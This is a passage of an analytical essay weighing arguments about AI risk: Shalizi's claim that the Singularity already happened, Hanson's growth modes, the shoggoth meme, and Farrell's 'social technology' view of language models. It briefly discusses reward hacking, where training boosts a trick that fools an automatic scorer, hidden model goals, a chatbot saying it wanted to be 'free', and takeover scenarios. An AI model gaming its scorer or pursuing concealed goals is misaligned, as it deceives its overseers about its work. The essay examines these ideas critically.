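One objection to the evolution analogy is that developers can watch what a model does, alter the training and start again, whereas nobody was overseeing natural selection to correct the human sweet tooth. Grace's point about faces is another, since learning from human examples has so far given results fairly close to those examples. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the second stage of training rewards results more than resemblance to human examples, and that everything developers have observed comes from the safe side of the gap. This reply is consistent, but it means that good behaviour in existing models can hardly count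 against the theory, so the confidence expressed in the title has to rest on reasoning and analogies.

The growth equations matter less to this version of the argument, since Yudkowsky no longer thinks a dangerous leap requires self-improvement. The speed of AI progress would still determine how much warning there is, and that speed depends heavily on how much AI systems can accelerate AI research.

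### AI systems at work on AI research

The share of a laboratory's research that AI systems do is an obvious thing to measure, but a large share need not mean much faster progress. Suppose, for illustration, that the share rises from almost nothing to a quarter of the working time, that the AI does its part instantly, and that the rest takes as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 75, making research about 1.33 times as fast.

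To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation is crude, since AI would presumably speed up some of the remaining work too, and a laboratory with cheap labour may run experiments it would never have tried before. But it shows that AI could do a large share of research while the remaining human work, or the wait for experiments to finish on scarce chips, limits the overall pace.

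In Bostrom's terms, a rising share would mean that AI supplies a growing part of the optimisation power. It would not measure recalcitrance, which is needed to tell which of the three curves applies. Nobody could extrapolate the trend far either, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent. A better test would be whether the time between comparable advances keeps shrinking as the share rises, after allowing for laboratories' yearly increases in spending and computing power.

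## The claim that the Singularity has already happened

The historical half of the Economist essay comes from Cosma Shalizi's blog post of 28 November 2010, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. Shalizi (2010) wrote that the Singularity has happened, that people call it the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. In physics, an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it, so the title puts the Singularity among the causes of the present.

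The post is a few paragraphs long. Shalizi introduced its idea as a "semi-crank pet notion" that Felix Gilman's novel *The Half-Made World* had reminded him of, and he still called it semi-crank in *On Shoggothim* (2023), his note on the Economist essay. It would be unfair to read the post as a treatise, but Farrell and others have since built a good deal on it.

### The checklist

Shalizi lists six things that people expect of a Singularity and answers each with "Check". The first is technological growth that is exponential and so unpredictable that even geniuses fail to extrapolate it. *Hyperbolic growth* uses the economic historian Brad DeLong's estimates to list how long world output, a rough stand-in for technology, took to double. The doubling that ended around 1570 took 600 years, and the next three, which run to 1900, took 200, 100 and 40 years. These shrinking times fit the core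 claim of Kurzweil's school, that technology feeds on itself and speeds up. Vinge's theme is unpredictability, but he expects it because minds better than ours will be making the decisions, whereas Victorians failed to foresee the twentieth century because inventions are hard to foresee.

DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, gives good evidence for the second item, upheaval in human life. Through almost all of history, people typically farmed, herded, wove and dug. In the richest cities, only a small and shrinking minority now do this work, and they mostly control machines. DeLong adds that before 1800 the economy looked nearly the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so a historian needed about 500 years to see much change. The future did become different in kind, as Vinge's school expects, but without superhuman minds.

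The third item, the collapse of distance, is another case of accelerating change. The novelist Terry Bisson, who also claims in *The Singularity* that the event has already happened, illustrates the collapse with his mother's life. She grew up in western Kentucky, thirty miles from the nearest city, and the trip there took a night on a steamboat. She later flew to New York in three hours, and two weeks before she died, her daughter phoned her from Thailand.

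Shalizi's fourth item is an embrace of the fusion of humanity and machines. He gives no example of it, and it is probably his weakest item. A mill worker who keeps pace with a loom has joined a machine in some sense, but Kurzweil and Vinge meant a much closer union, between brain and computer.

The last two items matter most for the later essays. One is the creation of "vast, inhuman distributed systems" of information-processing, communication and control, by which Shalizi means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracies, public or private. He calls them "the coldest of all cold monsters", Nietzsche's name for the state, and writes that they treat people like straw dogs, ritual figures that the ancient Chinese honoured in a ceremony and then threw away. The other is the systems' implacable drive to draw more and more of the world into themselves.

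Shalizi apologises for the word "drive", which he calls the best he can do. He rejects "agenda" and "purpose" as too anthropomorphic, because they would hide how new and strange these systems are. A purpose requires someone who has a goal. When a merchant starts buying cheaper cloth from a village two valleys away, the market expands to include that village, although no one wanted a larger market. Similarly, an office that has to tax a district grows because it needs a register, and then clerks to keep it. Such growth can be very hard to stop, partly because it doesn't depend on a decision that someone could reverse.

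He is just as careful about intelligence, describing the systems as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". A person who works out that tin is scarce understands something about tin, but a rising price conveys the scarcity without any understanding. Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out experience, so he would not use it to decide what counts as intelligent.

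Shalizi's caution weakens his argument. One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a large network that wakes up together with its users. If Shalizi had claimed that markets were minds of this sort, he could have argued that the nineteenth century met Vinge's main condition. Because he denies it, his checklist matches the effects Vinge predicted but not their cause.

### The Long Industrial Revolution

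The date of 1918 is hard to defend. On the *Hyperbolic growth* list, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years and ended in 1975. Much of what astonished Bisson's mother, such as radio speeches, television and passenger flights, also came after the First World War.

In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), which misdates Shalizi's post to 2012, Farrell writes of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago. His *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) tells readers to discard the claim about 1918 and describes a "Slow Singularity", in which mechanised workshops, electricity, computers and AI are successive rounds of a transformation still under way. Shalizi now accepts the longer period too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell write that the Singularity began with the Industrial Revolution and that AI is best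 understood as another stage of it.

DeLong's position is somewhere between the two. He calls 1776 to 1914 the real singularity in human history, but he thinks the world it produced is only half made. When he wrote in 2013, a tenth of the world's people lived in countries where income per head was above $20,000 a year. He expects much of the history of this century and the next to be about the rest climbing toward that level.

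The longer period fits the figures better, but it weakens the claim that the Singularity is in the past. If the transformation did not end in 1918 and is still under way, part of it is yet to come, and the idea of a Long Industrial Revolution allows for the next stage to be the largest.

The starting date is also imprecise, because the nineteenth century expanded systems that already existed. Farrell and Shalizi themselves call bureaucracy an ancient technology, and DeLong, introducing Shalizi's *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), dates humanity's collective intelligence to the arrival of writing and calculation around 3000 BC.

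### Machines that design better machines

Good's intelligence explosion is the one meaning of Singularity that industrialisation plainly doesn't fit. Nineteenth-century machine tools cut the parts for more accurate machine tools, but people designed the new tools.

There was still a feedback loop, because a larger economy lets more people try out more innovations, some of which make the economy larger again. But the loop depended on human beings, who take about twenty years to grow up and learn a trade. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much shorter than ten to twenty years would require radical changes in fertility, though this limit might not hold if machine intelligence could replace human labour. Machine intelligence, the item missing from Shalizi's checklist, could therefore remove the limit on how fast everything else on it happens.

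A comment under a short reply to Shalizi at The New Atlantis quotes Vinge as saying that without superhuman intelligence there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". That is a fair description of the twentieth century, but Vinge offered it as the alternative to a Singularity.

The reply raises a different objection, that a Singularity which can happen without our noticing cannot be the one its believers hope for. This is less convincing, because people did notice. Nietzsche had no word for a Singularity, but he saw that something enormous had begun. He wrote that nobody had yet dared to draw the thousand-year conclusion from the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph.

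### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, agrees with Shalizi that a singularity has already happened. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum that year, he wrote that the Industrial Revolution was clearly worthy of the name "singularity". He considers the arrival of farming an earlier one, and he expects another.

His reasoning goes back to Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised until 2000. He took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and looked for the simplest set of exponential curves that would fit two million years of history. Three were enough, if he joined them with the formula

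C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where x is the output of the old way of living and y that of the new one. If a is 1, the two simply add. A higher value makes the changeover sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson's best fit gave 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and drew workers from it.

| Growth mode | Doubling time in Hanson's paper (May 2000 version) | Doubling time in his 2008 article |
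|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | about 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 15 years |
| Inferred next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | a week to a month |

The last row comes from assuming that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. In the paper, each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before it, if the slow growth of animal brains counts as the mode before foraging. Dividing 6.3 years by those factors gives one to two weeks. The 2008 article uses factors of 60 and 250, but dividing its 15 years by them gives three months and about three weeks. The published range of a week to a month follows only if the article's factors are applied to the paper's 6.3 years.

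The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, which would take growth of nearly 12 percent a year. That is the pace the economy would approach at the end of a long, slow changeover to industry, and Hanson's preferred fit had the new mode overtaking the old one only in about 2020. Growth has instead slowed since 1975. *Hyperbolic growth* gives 20 years for the doubling that ended in 1995 and longer for the next one. Applied to a doubling time of 20 years, Hanson's 2008 factors imply an economy that doubles every one to four months. His conclusion therefore still holds after the correction, though it was never very precise.

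Hanson tested his method by asking what it would have predicted from data up to 1900. A version that adds four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold growth. This match seems to contradict Shalizi's first item, since total output may have been fairly predictable even if particular inventions weren't. But Hanson chose the form of the model after seeing the century's growth, and the version he prefers predicted only a 22-fold increase.

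The evidence is much thinner for earlier eras. In Hanson's article, the foraging population grows from about 10,000 to about 4 million in two million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. The figure of a quarter of a million years per doubling is an average over that whole span, and steady growth is an assumption. In *Testing My Growth Model* Hanson admits that data on the early eras are pretty poor. His forecast also relies on only two economic transitions, or three if the one involving brains is counted. Some of the dates his method gave for the next transition, such as 1976 and 1996, had passed before he finished the paper. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

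Others see the same history as a single accelerating curve, with no separate modes. Hanson found that a curve of this type fitted much worse than his own and went to infinity in 2004. A 1960 paper in *Science* used one to predict an infinite human population on Friday, 13 November 2026. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the question himself wrote that the data are so bad, elaborate mathematics may add little to informal argument. If the single-curve reading is right, the Industrial Revolution was a steep part of that curve, and Shalizi and Hanson are both wrong to treat it as a separate event.

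The better part of Hanson's case is about labour. In his 2008 article he notes that wages take about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so an improvement in any one industry can't speed up the whole economy much. Machines that matched people at most mental tasks could speed it up far more. Factories could make them faster than parents can raise new workers, and their cost would fall with the cost of computing. Faster growth would also put more money into improving computers. Because the machines would only need to equal people, Hanson's jump requires neither superintelligence nor Good's chain of ever-better designs. He doesn't expect the machines to exterminate anyone, because they would be part of the human economy, but he thinks most income would no longer come from human work.

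### From "it happened" to "it is not ahead of us"

Farrell states the reassuring conclusion openly in *Shoggoths amongst us*: "When you understand this properly, you stop worrying about the Singularity." As it stands, this doesn't follow, because the fact that something has happened once is no reason to think it won't happen again, and for many things it is a reason to think it will.

The inference would be valid if a Singularity could happen only once. Readers disputed this premise within hours of Nielsen Hayden's *Awaiting the owl* (2010), a blog post that reprinted Shalizi's text. One pointed out that a gram of water warmed from 200 to 400 kelvin first melts and then boils, and saw no reason why human history should have only one such change. Others proposed language, farming and writing as earlier cases. DeLong also gives Farrell little support on this point. His answer to the Economist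 essay, *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, describes a long series of economic orders, each replacing the last. When he reposted his 2013 essay, he wrote that we "may well never" see so profound a change happen so quickly again, but only as a guess.

Bisson adds the premise that the curve of progress is S-shaped and has begun to flatten. He sees the internet as a refinement of the telephone and the television. The longer doubling times since 1975 are some evidence that progress is flattening. The *Singularity review repost* (2012) on the blog Crooked Timber adds that a haircut takes as long as it did a century ago. But a new curve can start after another flattens. Farming societies grew at a slow, steady pace for thousands of years, so an observer in 1700 would have had better grounds than Bisson for thinking the great changes were over.

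A defender could also argue that humanity survived the last Singularity and so will survive the next. Industrialisation ruined many lives but left more people alive, and on average much richer, than before. This is some comfort, but the sample is biased, because we could not have observed a transition that killed everyone.

Farrell's argument is more plausible as a claim about what form the next change will take. He writes that earlier changes took decades because new machines required social reorganisation and political struggle, so AI will probably spread slowly and unevenly too. This follows only if people continue to do the work, design the machines and reorganise the institutions. They did so in every case in economic history, so we can't learn from history alone what would happen if they stopped.

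## Markets, bureaucracies and democracies as inhuman systems

Farrell and Shalizi open their Economist essay with an internet drawing of a monster called a shoggoth and use it to connect Shalizi's 2010 idea about markets and bureaucracies with language models. The shoggoth comes from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a short novel that the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931 and published in 1936. Explorers in Antarctica find a ruined city whose carvings record the history of an alien species, the Old Ones. Shoggoths were huge masses of protoplasm that could grow whatever limbs or organs a job needed. The Old Ones bred them as slaves and controlled them by hypnotic suggestion. In time the shoggoths acquired what Lovecraft, in a passage that Language Log reprints, calls "a dangerous degree of accidental intelligence", and they rebelled.

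Lovecraft doesn't explain why the shoggoths rebelled, writing only that their will "echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it". *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay sympathetic to AI safety, compares the uprising to a malfunction in a badly calibrated machine. Long after killing their masters, the shoggoths still imitate their voices and make clumsy copies of their carvings. The essay concludes that people must not create shoggoths.

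### How the shoggoth came to stand for a language model

Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024), trace the comparison with AI to June 2015, when someone posted on Reddit a leaked picture from a Google project that made neural networks "dream". It showed a slug-like thing covered in eyes, and a reader asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. In late December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Twitter user called Tetraspace used the monster to represent the model itself. Know Your Meme dates the post to the 30th and Goujon and Ricci to the 31st, perhaps because of time zones.

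Tetraspace's rough drawing showed two nearly identical creatures with tentacles. One was labeled "GPT-3", an OpenAI language model from 2020. The other was labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and wore a small smiling mask.

A more elaborate version from February 2023, by a user called anthrupad, became the best known. It has three parts, which Lambert, in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, matches to three stages of training:

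- The monster's body is the raw text predictor, which can continue a threat as readily as a sermon.
- A human face on the body stands for supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model on a smaller set of example answers so that it behaves like someone in a conversation.
- A yellow smiley on the end of a feeler stands for RLHF, which makes insults and bomb-making instructions less likely.

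The drawing's proportions imply that almost everything in the model comes from the first stage. That was fair in early 2023, but AI companies have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the image is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these models.

Yudkowsky and Elon Musk both posted about the shoggoth, and Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used anthrupad's drawing to explain training in a thread with nearly 700,000 views. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, brought it to a general audience in an article on 30 May 2023. Earlier that year, a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told him it wanted to be "free" and "alive", and a friend in the industry had congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". According to Farrell and Shalizi, Roose reported that the meme expressed technology people's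 "anxieties" about language models.

Many rationalists took the drawing as a warning that a model's polite answers are poor evidence of what it would do in a situation its training didn't cover. They disagreed about what was under the mask. In March 2023 the LessWrong user Robert_AIZI asked, in *Why do we assume there is a real shoggoth behind the LLM?*, what evidence anyone had for a separate intelligence with its own goals. He was responding partly to Yudkowsky, who had written that "the actual shoggoth" has a motivation. One reader answered that he had always assumed the shoggoth was masks all the way down, which was why it had so many eyes. Another, Gwern, objected that masks don't compute anything, so something else has to do the acting.

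The image of a monster therefore combines two claims. The first, that models work differently from people and nobody fully understands them, is true. The second, that they have hidden and horrible goals, is much stronger, and the image is not evidence for it.

### A monster made of human writing

Farrell accepts that a language model is too vast for any single mind to take in. But he argues that the alien mass is condensed human thought, and that behind the shoggoth "lurks what we have said and written", seen from outside. In *On Shoggothim*, Shalizi takes up the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that a model is more like a library catalogue than an individual mind.

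This reading is closer to the meme's origin than it may appear. Goujon and Ricci show that Tetraspace drew the two creatures in reply to a post claiming that GPT-3 is a mirror and that people modified it because they couldn't accept the truth about it. On this view, the horror under the mask was a reflection of humanity.

Human origins offer only limited reassurance, however. Lovecraft's shoggoths also had no language except their masters', and they still killed their masters. Farrell and Shalizi count markets, bureaucracies and democracies as shoggoths too, and this is the more important half of the argument.

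Farrell traces these systems to the problem of scale. People in a traditional village knew the squire they owed rent to and the neighbours they traded with, and this knowledge was enough to run the village. It was little use for dealing with strangers, so they might have been unable to work with someone who lived twenty miles away. Large societies need summaries that strangers can act on.

### Prices, categories and votes

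The two authors have since adopted the term "coarse-graining" for such a summary, which keeps some features of a complex reality and discards the rest. It can be described as a function f that gives the same value for many different situations. If f(x) = f(y) although x and y differ, the summary is "lossy", meaning that someone who sees only the value can't tell whether it came from x or y.

Prices are the classic case. By the 1940s economists had worked out what the best use of resources would look like to someone who knew everyone's wants and means. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected that nobody has this knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people. In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises in both cases, and the people who use tin use less of it without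 needing to know the cause. Hayek calls it "very significant" that the cause doesn't matter, in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate*.

In the notation above, f(new use) = f(lost mine), and Hayek argues that the price is useful because it leaves out the difference. No buyer could study all the world's mines before ordering tin. But the difference sometimes matters. A cannery deciding whether to rebuild its production line for aluminium would want to know whether a mine has closed for a month or for good. A price also reflects what people want only to the extent that they can pay for it.

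On bureaucracy, Farrell draws on the political scientist James Scott, who wrote *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott describes how officials replaced detailed local knowledge with simplified categories that made society "legible", so that they could count, tax and organise it. For example, one family might mow a meadow in June and another graze it in autumn, while poorer neighbours gather firewood at its edge. The tax register has room for only one owner, so the official records the family that mows. A clerk in the capital who has never seen the meadow can now send a bill. If a court later treats the register as complete, the other users lose their rights, and the way the village uses the land changes to match the register.

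Scott accepted that a large liberal democracy needs legibility. General rules also make officials' decisions somewhat less arbitrary. He thought the danger was greatest where rulers could impose their simplified picture whether or not it matched reality. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved.

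Democracies have to summarise what the public wants. Farrell discusses opinion polls, which give politicians an imperfect snapshot, and national parties, which organise political debate. An invented election with five voters and three issues shows how a party vote can hide what most people want. Two voters agree with the Blue party on housing, schools and roads. The other three each agree with Blue on one issue, a different one for each voter, and with the Green party on the other two. Everyone votes for the party they agree with on more issues, so Green wins by three votes to two, even though three voters agree with Blue on every issue taken separately. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A poll on each issue would reveal the Blue majorities, but it would usually miss how strongly people felt, and it might record opinions that some of them formed only when the pollster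 asked.

Ted Chiang made a similar point about language models in February 2023, when he called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. The JPEG format shrinks photographs by discarding fine detail, which a computer approximates when it opens the file. The result usually looks blurred, so viewers know that something is missing. But a language model fills gaps with fluent sentences, and a false one can look exactly like a true one. Farrell agrees with Chiang but says that prices, official categories and polls arguably lose as much information as language models do, and perhaps more.

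Models have their own pattern of loss, because training usually aims at good average performance. Suppose a model has to sort 1,000 letters, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 are unusual. One version sorts every ordinary letter correctly and every unusual one wrongly, so it is 98 percent accurate. Another sorts 950 ordinary letters and 18 unusual ones correctly, so it is 96.8 percent accurate. Training that rewards average accuracy will favour the first version, although it fails everyone who wrote an unusual letter.

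### Grading grain in Chicago

In *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), the historian William Cronon describes a case in which a summary moved money from one group to another. Merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago wanted to trade grain across the country, which was hard while each buyer had to inspect each load. They sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could order it without seeing it. The owners of grain elevators, the tall warehouses that stored the grain, bought from farmers by grade and mixed their purchases.

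The following numbers are invented. Grade 1 grain must be at least 95 percent clean and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while grade 2 sells for 90 cents. Two farmers each deliver 1,000 bushels to an elevator. One load is 99 percent clean and the other is 91 percent clean. The elevator's owner mixes them, and the mixture is 95 percent clean, so all of it qualifies as grade 1.

| Sale | Bushels | Clean grain | Grade | Total price |
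|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer to elevator | 1,000 | 99% | 1 | $1,000 |
| Second farmer to elevator | 1,000 | 91% | 2 | $900 |
| Elevator to buyer | 2,000 | 95% | 1 | $2,000 |

The elevator owner gains $100, less the cost of storage and mixing. He has not lied, and the buyer gets grain of exactly the promised quality. The farmers may suspect that the money should have been theirs, but it is hard to say which of them lost it. Suppose buyers paid for each percentage point of cleanness, with 95 percent grain still at $1.00 a bushel. If a point were worth 2.5 cents, the first farmer's grain would have been worth $1.10 a bushel and the second's 90 cents, so the first farmer lost the full $100. If a point were worth 1.25 cents, their grain would have been worth $1.05 and 95 cents, and each farmer lost $50. The total loss is the same either way, but how much each farmer lost depends on the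 price of a single point, and this market has no such price.

Grades also change what farmers do. The first farmer gets nothing for the extra four points of cleanness, so he might as well stop cleaning at 95 percent. His 990 bushels of clean grain would then be part of a load of about 1,042 bushels, and he would earn $42 more because of the extra dirt.

Grades gave the farmers access to distant buyers, so they would not necessarily have been better off without them. But they could reasonably want a finer scale or a share of the gain from mixing. According to Cronon, farmers felt that the elevator owners were stealing from them but struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was hard to explain. They could at least read the rule. When a language model sorts people or documents, there may be no equivalent of the 95 percent line that anyone can point to.

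### Who gains from a system that nobody understands

The elevator owners understood the grades, which fits a complaint from the left about the Economist essay. *Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* (2023), a blog post, contrasts Hayek's picture of a market too large for anyone to know with a tradition that begins with Marx. That tradition holds that people can explain the market rationally and that its air of mystery is a means of control. The post also notes a double standard. Admirers of the market celebrate its lack of conscience, but everyone expects bureaucracies to be accountable and parliaments to be representative.

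*Some Monsters Are Bigger Than Others* mainly disputes the essay's claim that "we eke out freedom by setting one against another". In the essay, bureaucracy limits the excesses of the market, democracy holds bureaucrats to account, and markets and bureaucracies restrain democracy. The post argues that no such balance has existed since the 1970s, because the market has reshaped the other two. Governments adopted commercial management and internal markets, and voters learned to see themselves as consumers of policies. The post predicts that the market will absorb language models as well, but credits the essay with treating AI as a matter of political choice.

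The historical claim is plausible but needs more support than a few examples. The point about mystery is stronger, and the Chicago case supports it, since a system that confuses most people may be quite clear to those who profit from it. Still, Hayek could be right that nobody knows everything that goes into the price of tin even if Marx was right about who gains from the market. Shalizi had answered part of the complaint a decade earlier, in a review that a reader quotes under the Language Log post. He argued that Marx hadn't sufficiently appreciated that a bureaucracy, or even a thoroughly democratic state, can be as cold a monster as the market. Replacing the market with a planning ministry would therefore put another inhuman system in its place.

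Neither author wants to abolish these systems. Farrell writes, "Our lives are impossible without them; still, they are terrifying." The systems let huge numbers of strangers feed and govern one another, and they look monstrous mainly to people who lose a job in a downturn, fall into the wrong official category or end up on the losing side of a majority. Farrell notes that even Hayek admitted markets are incapable of justice. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025), DeLong agrees that they are both necessary and frightening, and he adds professions, ideologies and corporations to the list. A Language Log reader proposed adding religions. A category this broad is little help in predicting how a particular system will behave. Details such as where a grade boundary falls and who may mix across it are more useful.

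### Systems that run on people

In *On Shoggothim*, Shalizi mentions that language models take in the products of human intelligence, whereas markets and states "actually run on human beings". This difference complicates the comparison. A tax office collects nothing if its clerks stay at home, dockers can close a port, and voters can remove a government. But the people who wrote a model's training text have already made their contribution, so the model would work exactly as before even if they all objected.

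The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because a clerk who refuses an order can be replaced and a shopkeeper who ignores a rise in wholesale prices may go bankrupt. DeLong's examples of people harmed by such systems include the bureaucracy of the Holocaust, which was staffed by people at every level. Models also depend, for now, on the people who make the chips, supply the electricity and maintain the data centres. Any of these workers could strike, and customers can refuse to use a model. But it takes far fewer people to keep a model running than to keep a market going, and most of those who run it directly work for the company that owns it.

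In a comment on the Language Log post, a reader named Seth wrote that people who fear AI imagine something that could exist without humanity, whereas every market, bureaucracy or democracy would end if humanity did. Another reader replied that the essay had already named this point and rejected it. But rejecting it takes an argument, and the resemblance between models and markets isn't enough, because a market can ruin many of its participants but can't outlive them all.

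"Inhuman" therefore means different things in the two halves of the comparison. Markets and bureaucracies are inhuman because they are indifferent to individuals and too large for anyone to understand. Models share both features and may be even harder to understand, since Farrell concedes that people can, at least in principle, follow the paper trail of an ordinary official decision. The machine that rationalists fear would also not need people. The comparison is helpful for thinking about displacement, because many people already live under powers they don't control, but it is much less helpful for thinking about extinction.

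Farrell writes that enslaved machines won't "rise up in anger" any more or less than markets and bureaucracies already have. The fear doesn't require anger, since Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't hate anyone and Lovecraft gave his shoggoths no grievance. Farrell's argument depends much more on his further claim that models can't make choices on their own behalf. DeLong, who is otherwise sympathetic, is less sure. He calls the new shoggoths "fast, adaptive, and—potentially—autonomous", and an autonomous one might not need the human cooperation that every market and bureaucracy has needed so far.

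## Whether large models are agents or social technologies

Farrell's view that a model can't make choices on its own behalf is now central to a longer argument, which he and Shalizi published in the journal Science in March 2025 with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. Their paper, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, calls it "fundamentally misconceived" to discuss large models as intelligent agents. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, Farrell and Shalizi went further and called the idea that models are agents in the making a "category error", a phrase that Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* quotes with approval.

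Farrell and colleagues claim in their Science paper that large models lack an agent's abilities, and that scaling, meaning more data and computing power for the same designs, won't supply them. They see "no reason, in principle" why an artificial system could not have these abilities, since human brains have them. Their claim is about particular machines, so later machines can count against it. This makes it weaker than the charge that thinking of a model as an agent is a "category error." The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's standard example of a category error is a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. More touring won't help him, because he has misunderstood what kind of thing a university is. If thinking of a model as an agent were a mistake like that, no experiment could vindicate it.

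### What the claim consists of

The argument has four parts:

- Large models summarise human writing, and they lose detail in the process, as prices do.
- They put users in touch with other people. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, at one remove, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.
- They have no intentions, and no conception of truth and falsity.
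- They are therefore not agents, nor are they on the way to becoming agents.

Models do summarise human writing and connect their users with the people who wrote it, but it doesn't follow that they aren't agents. A newly qualified doctor got nearly everything she knows from teachers and textbooks, and a patient who consults her is in a sense consulting them, but she still decides what to prescribe. Something can also be an agent while belonging to a social technology, as every clerk in a bureaucracy is. The argument therefore depends on the claim that models have no intentions.

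Compact's essay explains the belief in AI agents as a case of what Marxists call fetishism, in which a relation between people looks like a thing with a life of its own. This might explain why people make the mistake, but someone must first show that it is a mistake.

Part of the dispute is about the word "agent". Farrell and colleagues have in mind the abilities of people and other animals, which perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and then design new goals. Rationalists usually mean only a system that chooses actions over time in ways that tend to bring about some outcome. A chess program meets this weaker definition within its game, though it will never design a new goal. Another system could also meet only the weaker definition and still do a lot of damage.

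### From summarising text to getting results

Farrell and colleagues write that large models "simply sample and generate text and images". This is true of a model on its own. Engineers make an agent by putting the model in a loop where a program carries out the commands in the model's text, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The model still produces only text, but the text can now lead to actions.

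Reinforcement learning has also changed which text comes out. In a common version, engineers reward responses that score well but penalise the model for straying far from where it started. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, R(y) is the reward for that response and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result of training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

Suppose the original model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a solution earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. Solutions then have a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, compared with 0.99 for everything else, so the trained model succeeds more than 99 percent of the time.

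In this formula, π₀ is the summary of human writing that the critics describe, and a response with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero however large its reward. The exponential factor depends only on the score, not on what people tend to write, so it boosts a trick that fools an automatic scorer as much as an honest solution that earns the same reward.

The Science paper counts this stage of training as another human contribution, because tens of thousands of people rate models' answers. That was a fair account of the chatbots of 2023. When an automatic test scores a model's work, people still supply the test, but nobody has to look at how the model passed it.

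### Imitation and innovation in children

The Science paper relies on research by Gopnik's group for the difference between people and models. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) argues that language models are very good at passing on what people already know and much worse at finding out anything new. In the main experiment, participants chose an object to help with a task, such as drawing a circle without a compass. The options for that task were a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove. The ruler belongs with compasses but doesn't help, while the teapot looks nothing like a compass but has a round edge to trace. The stove is irrelevant. In a separate part of the study, participants said which object went best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

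The published version compares 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults with five language models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, text-davinci-003, an early Claude and Google's FLAN-T5. (An earlier abstract, *Discovering New Functions in Everyday Tools by Children, Adults and LLM's*, gives 40 adults.) When asked which objects go together, children chose correctly about 88 percent of the time, adults about 85 percent, and the models from roughly 60 to just over 80 percent. When the task required a new use for an object, children scored about 85 percent and adults over 95 percent. GPT-4 did best among the models, at about 75 percent, and text-davinci-003 did worst, at under 10 percent.

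OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 less than four months apart. The performance gap between them was more than six times the gap between GPT-4 and a group of small children, so even in 2023 the results were weak evidence of a permanent limit. The researchers seem to have known this, since they wrote in their full title that models cannot do these things "(yet)". All five models are now long out of date. The task also involved choosing among three objects, which is quite different from inventing something.

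Another difficulty in using the result against agency is that innovation and agency are different abilities. An animal with a small, fixed set of behaviors can still hunt. If models could only recombine what people have written, they would have trouble making discoveries, but they might still pursue a goal well with known methods. The experiment is better evidence against an intelligence explosion, which needs new ideas, than against models being agents.

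### Errors without a direction

Farrell and Shalizi's newer evidence comes from a paper on how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether a model that goes wrong is consistently pursuing the wrong goal or is doing nothing consistent at all. A rifle with bent sights puts every shot in the same wrong place, whereas an unsteady marksman scatters shots around the target. Statisticians call the consistent part of an error bias and the scatter variance, and for squared errors

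error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every error is the same, to 1, when the errors have no common direction.

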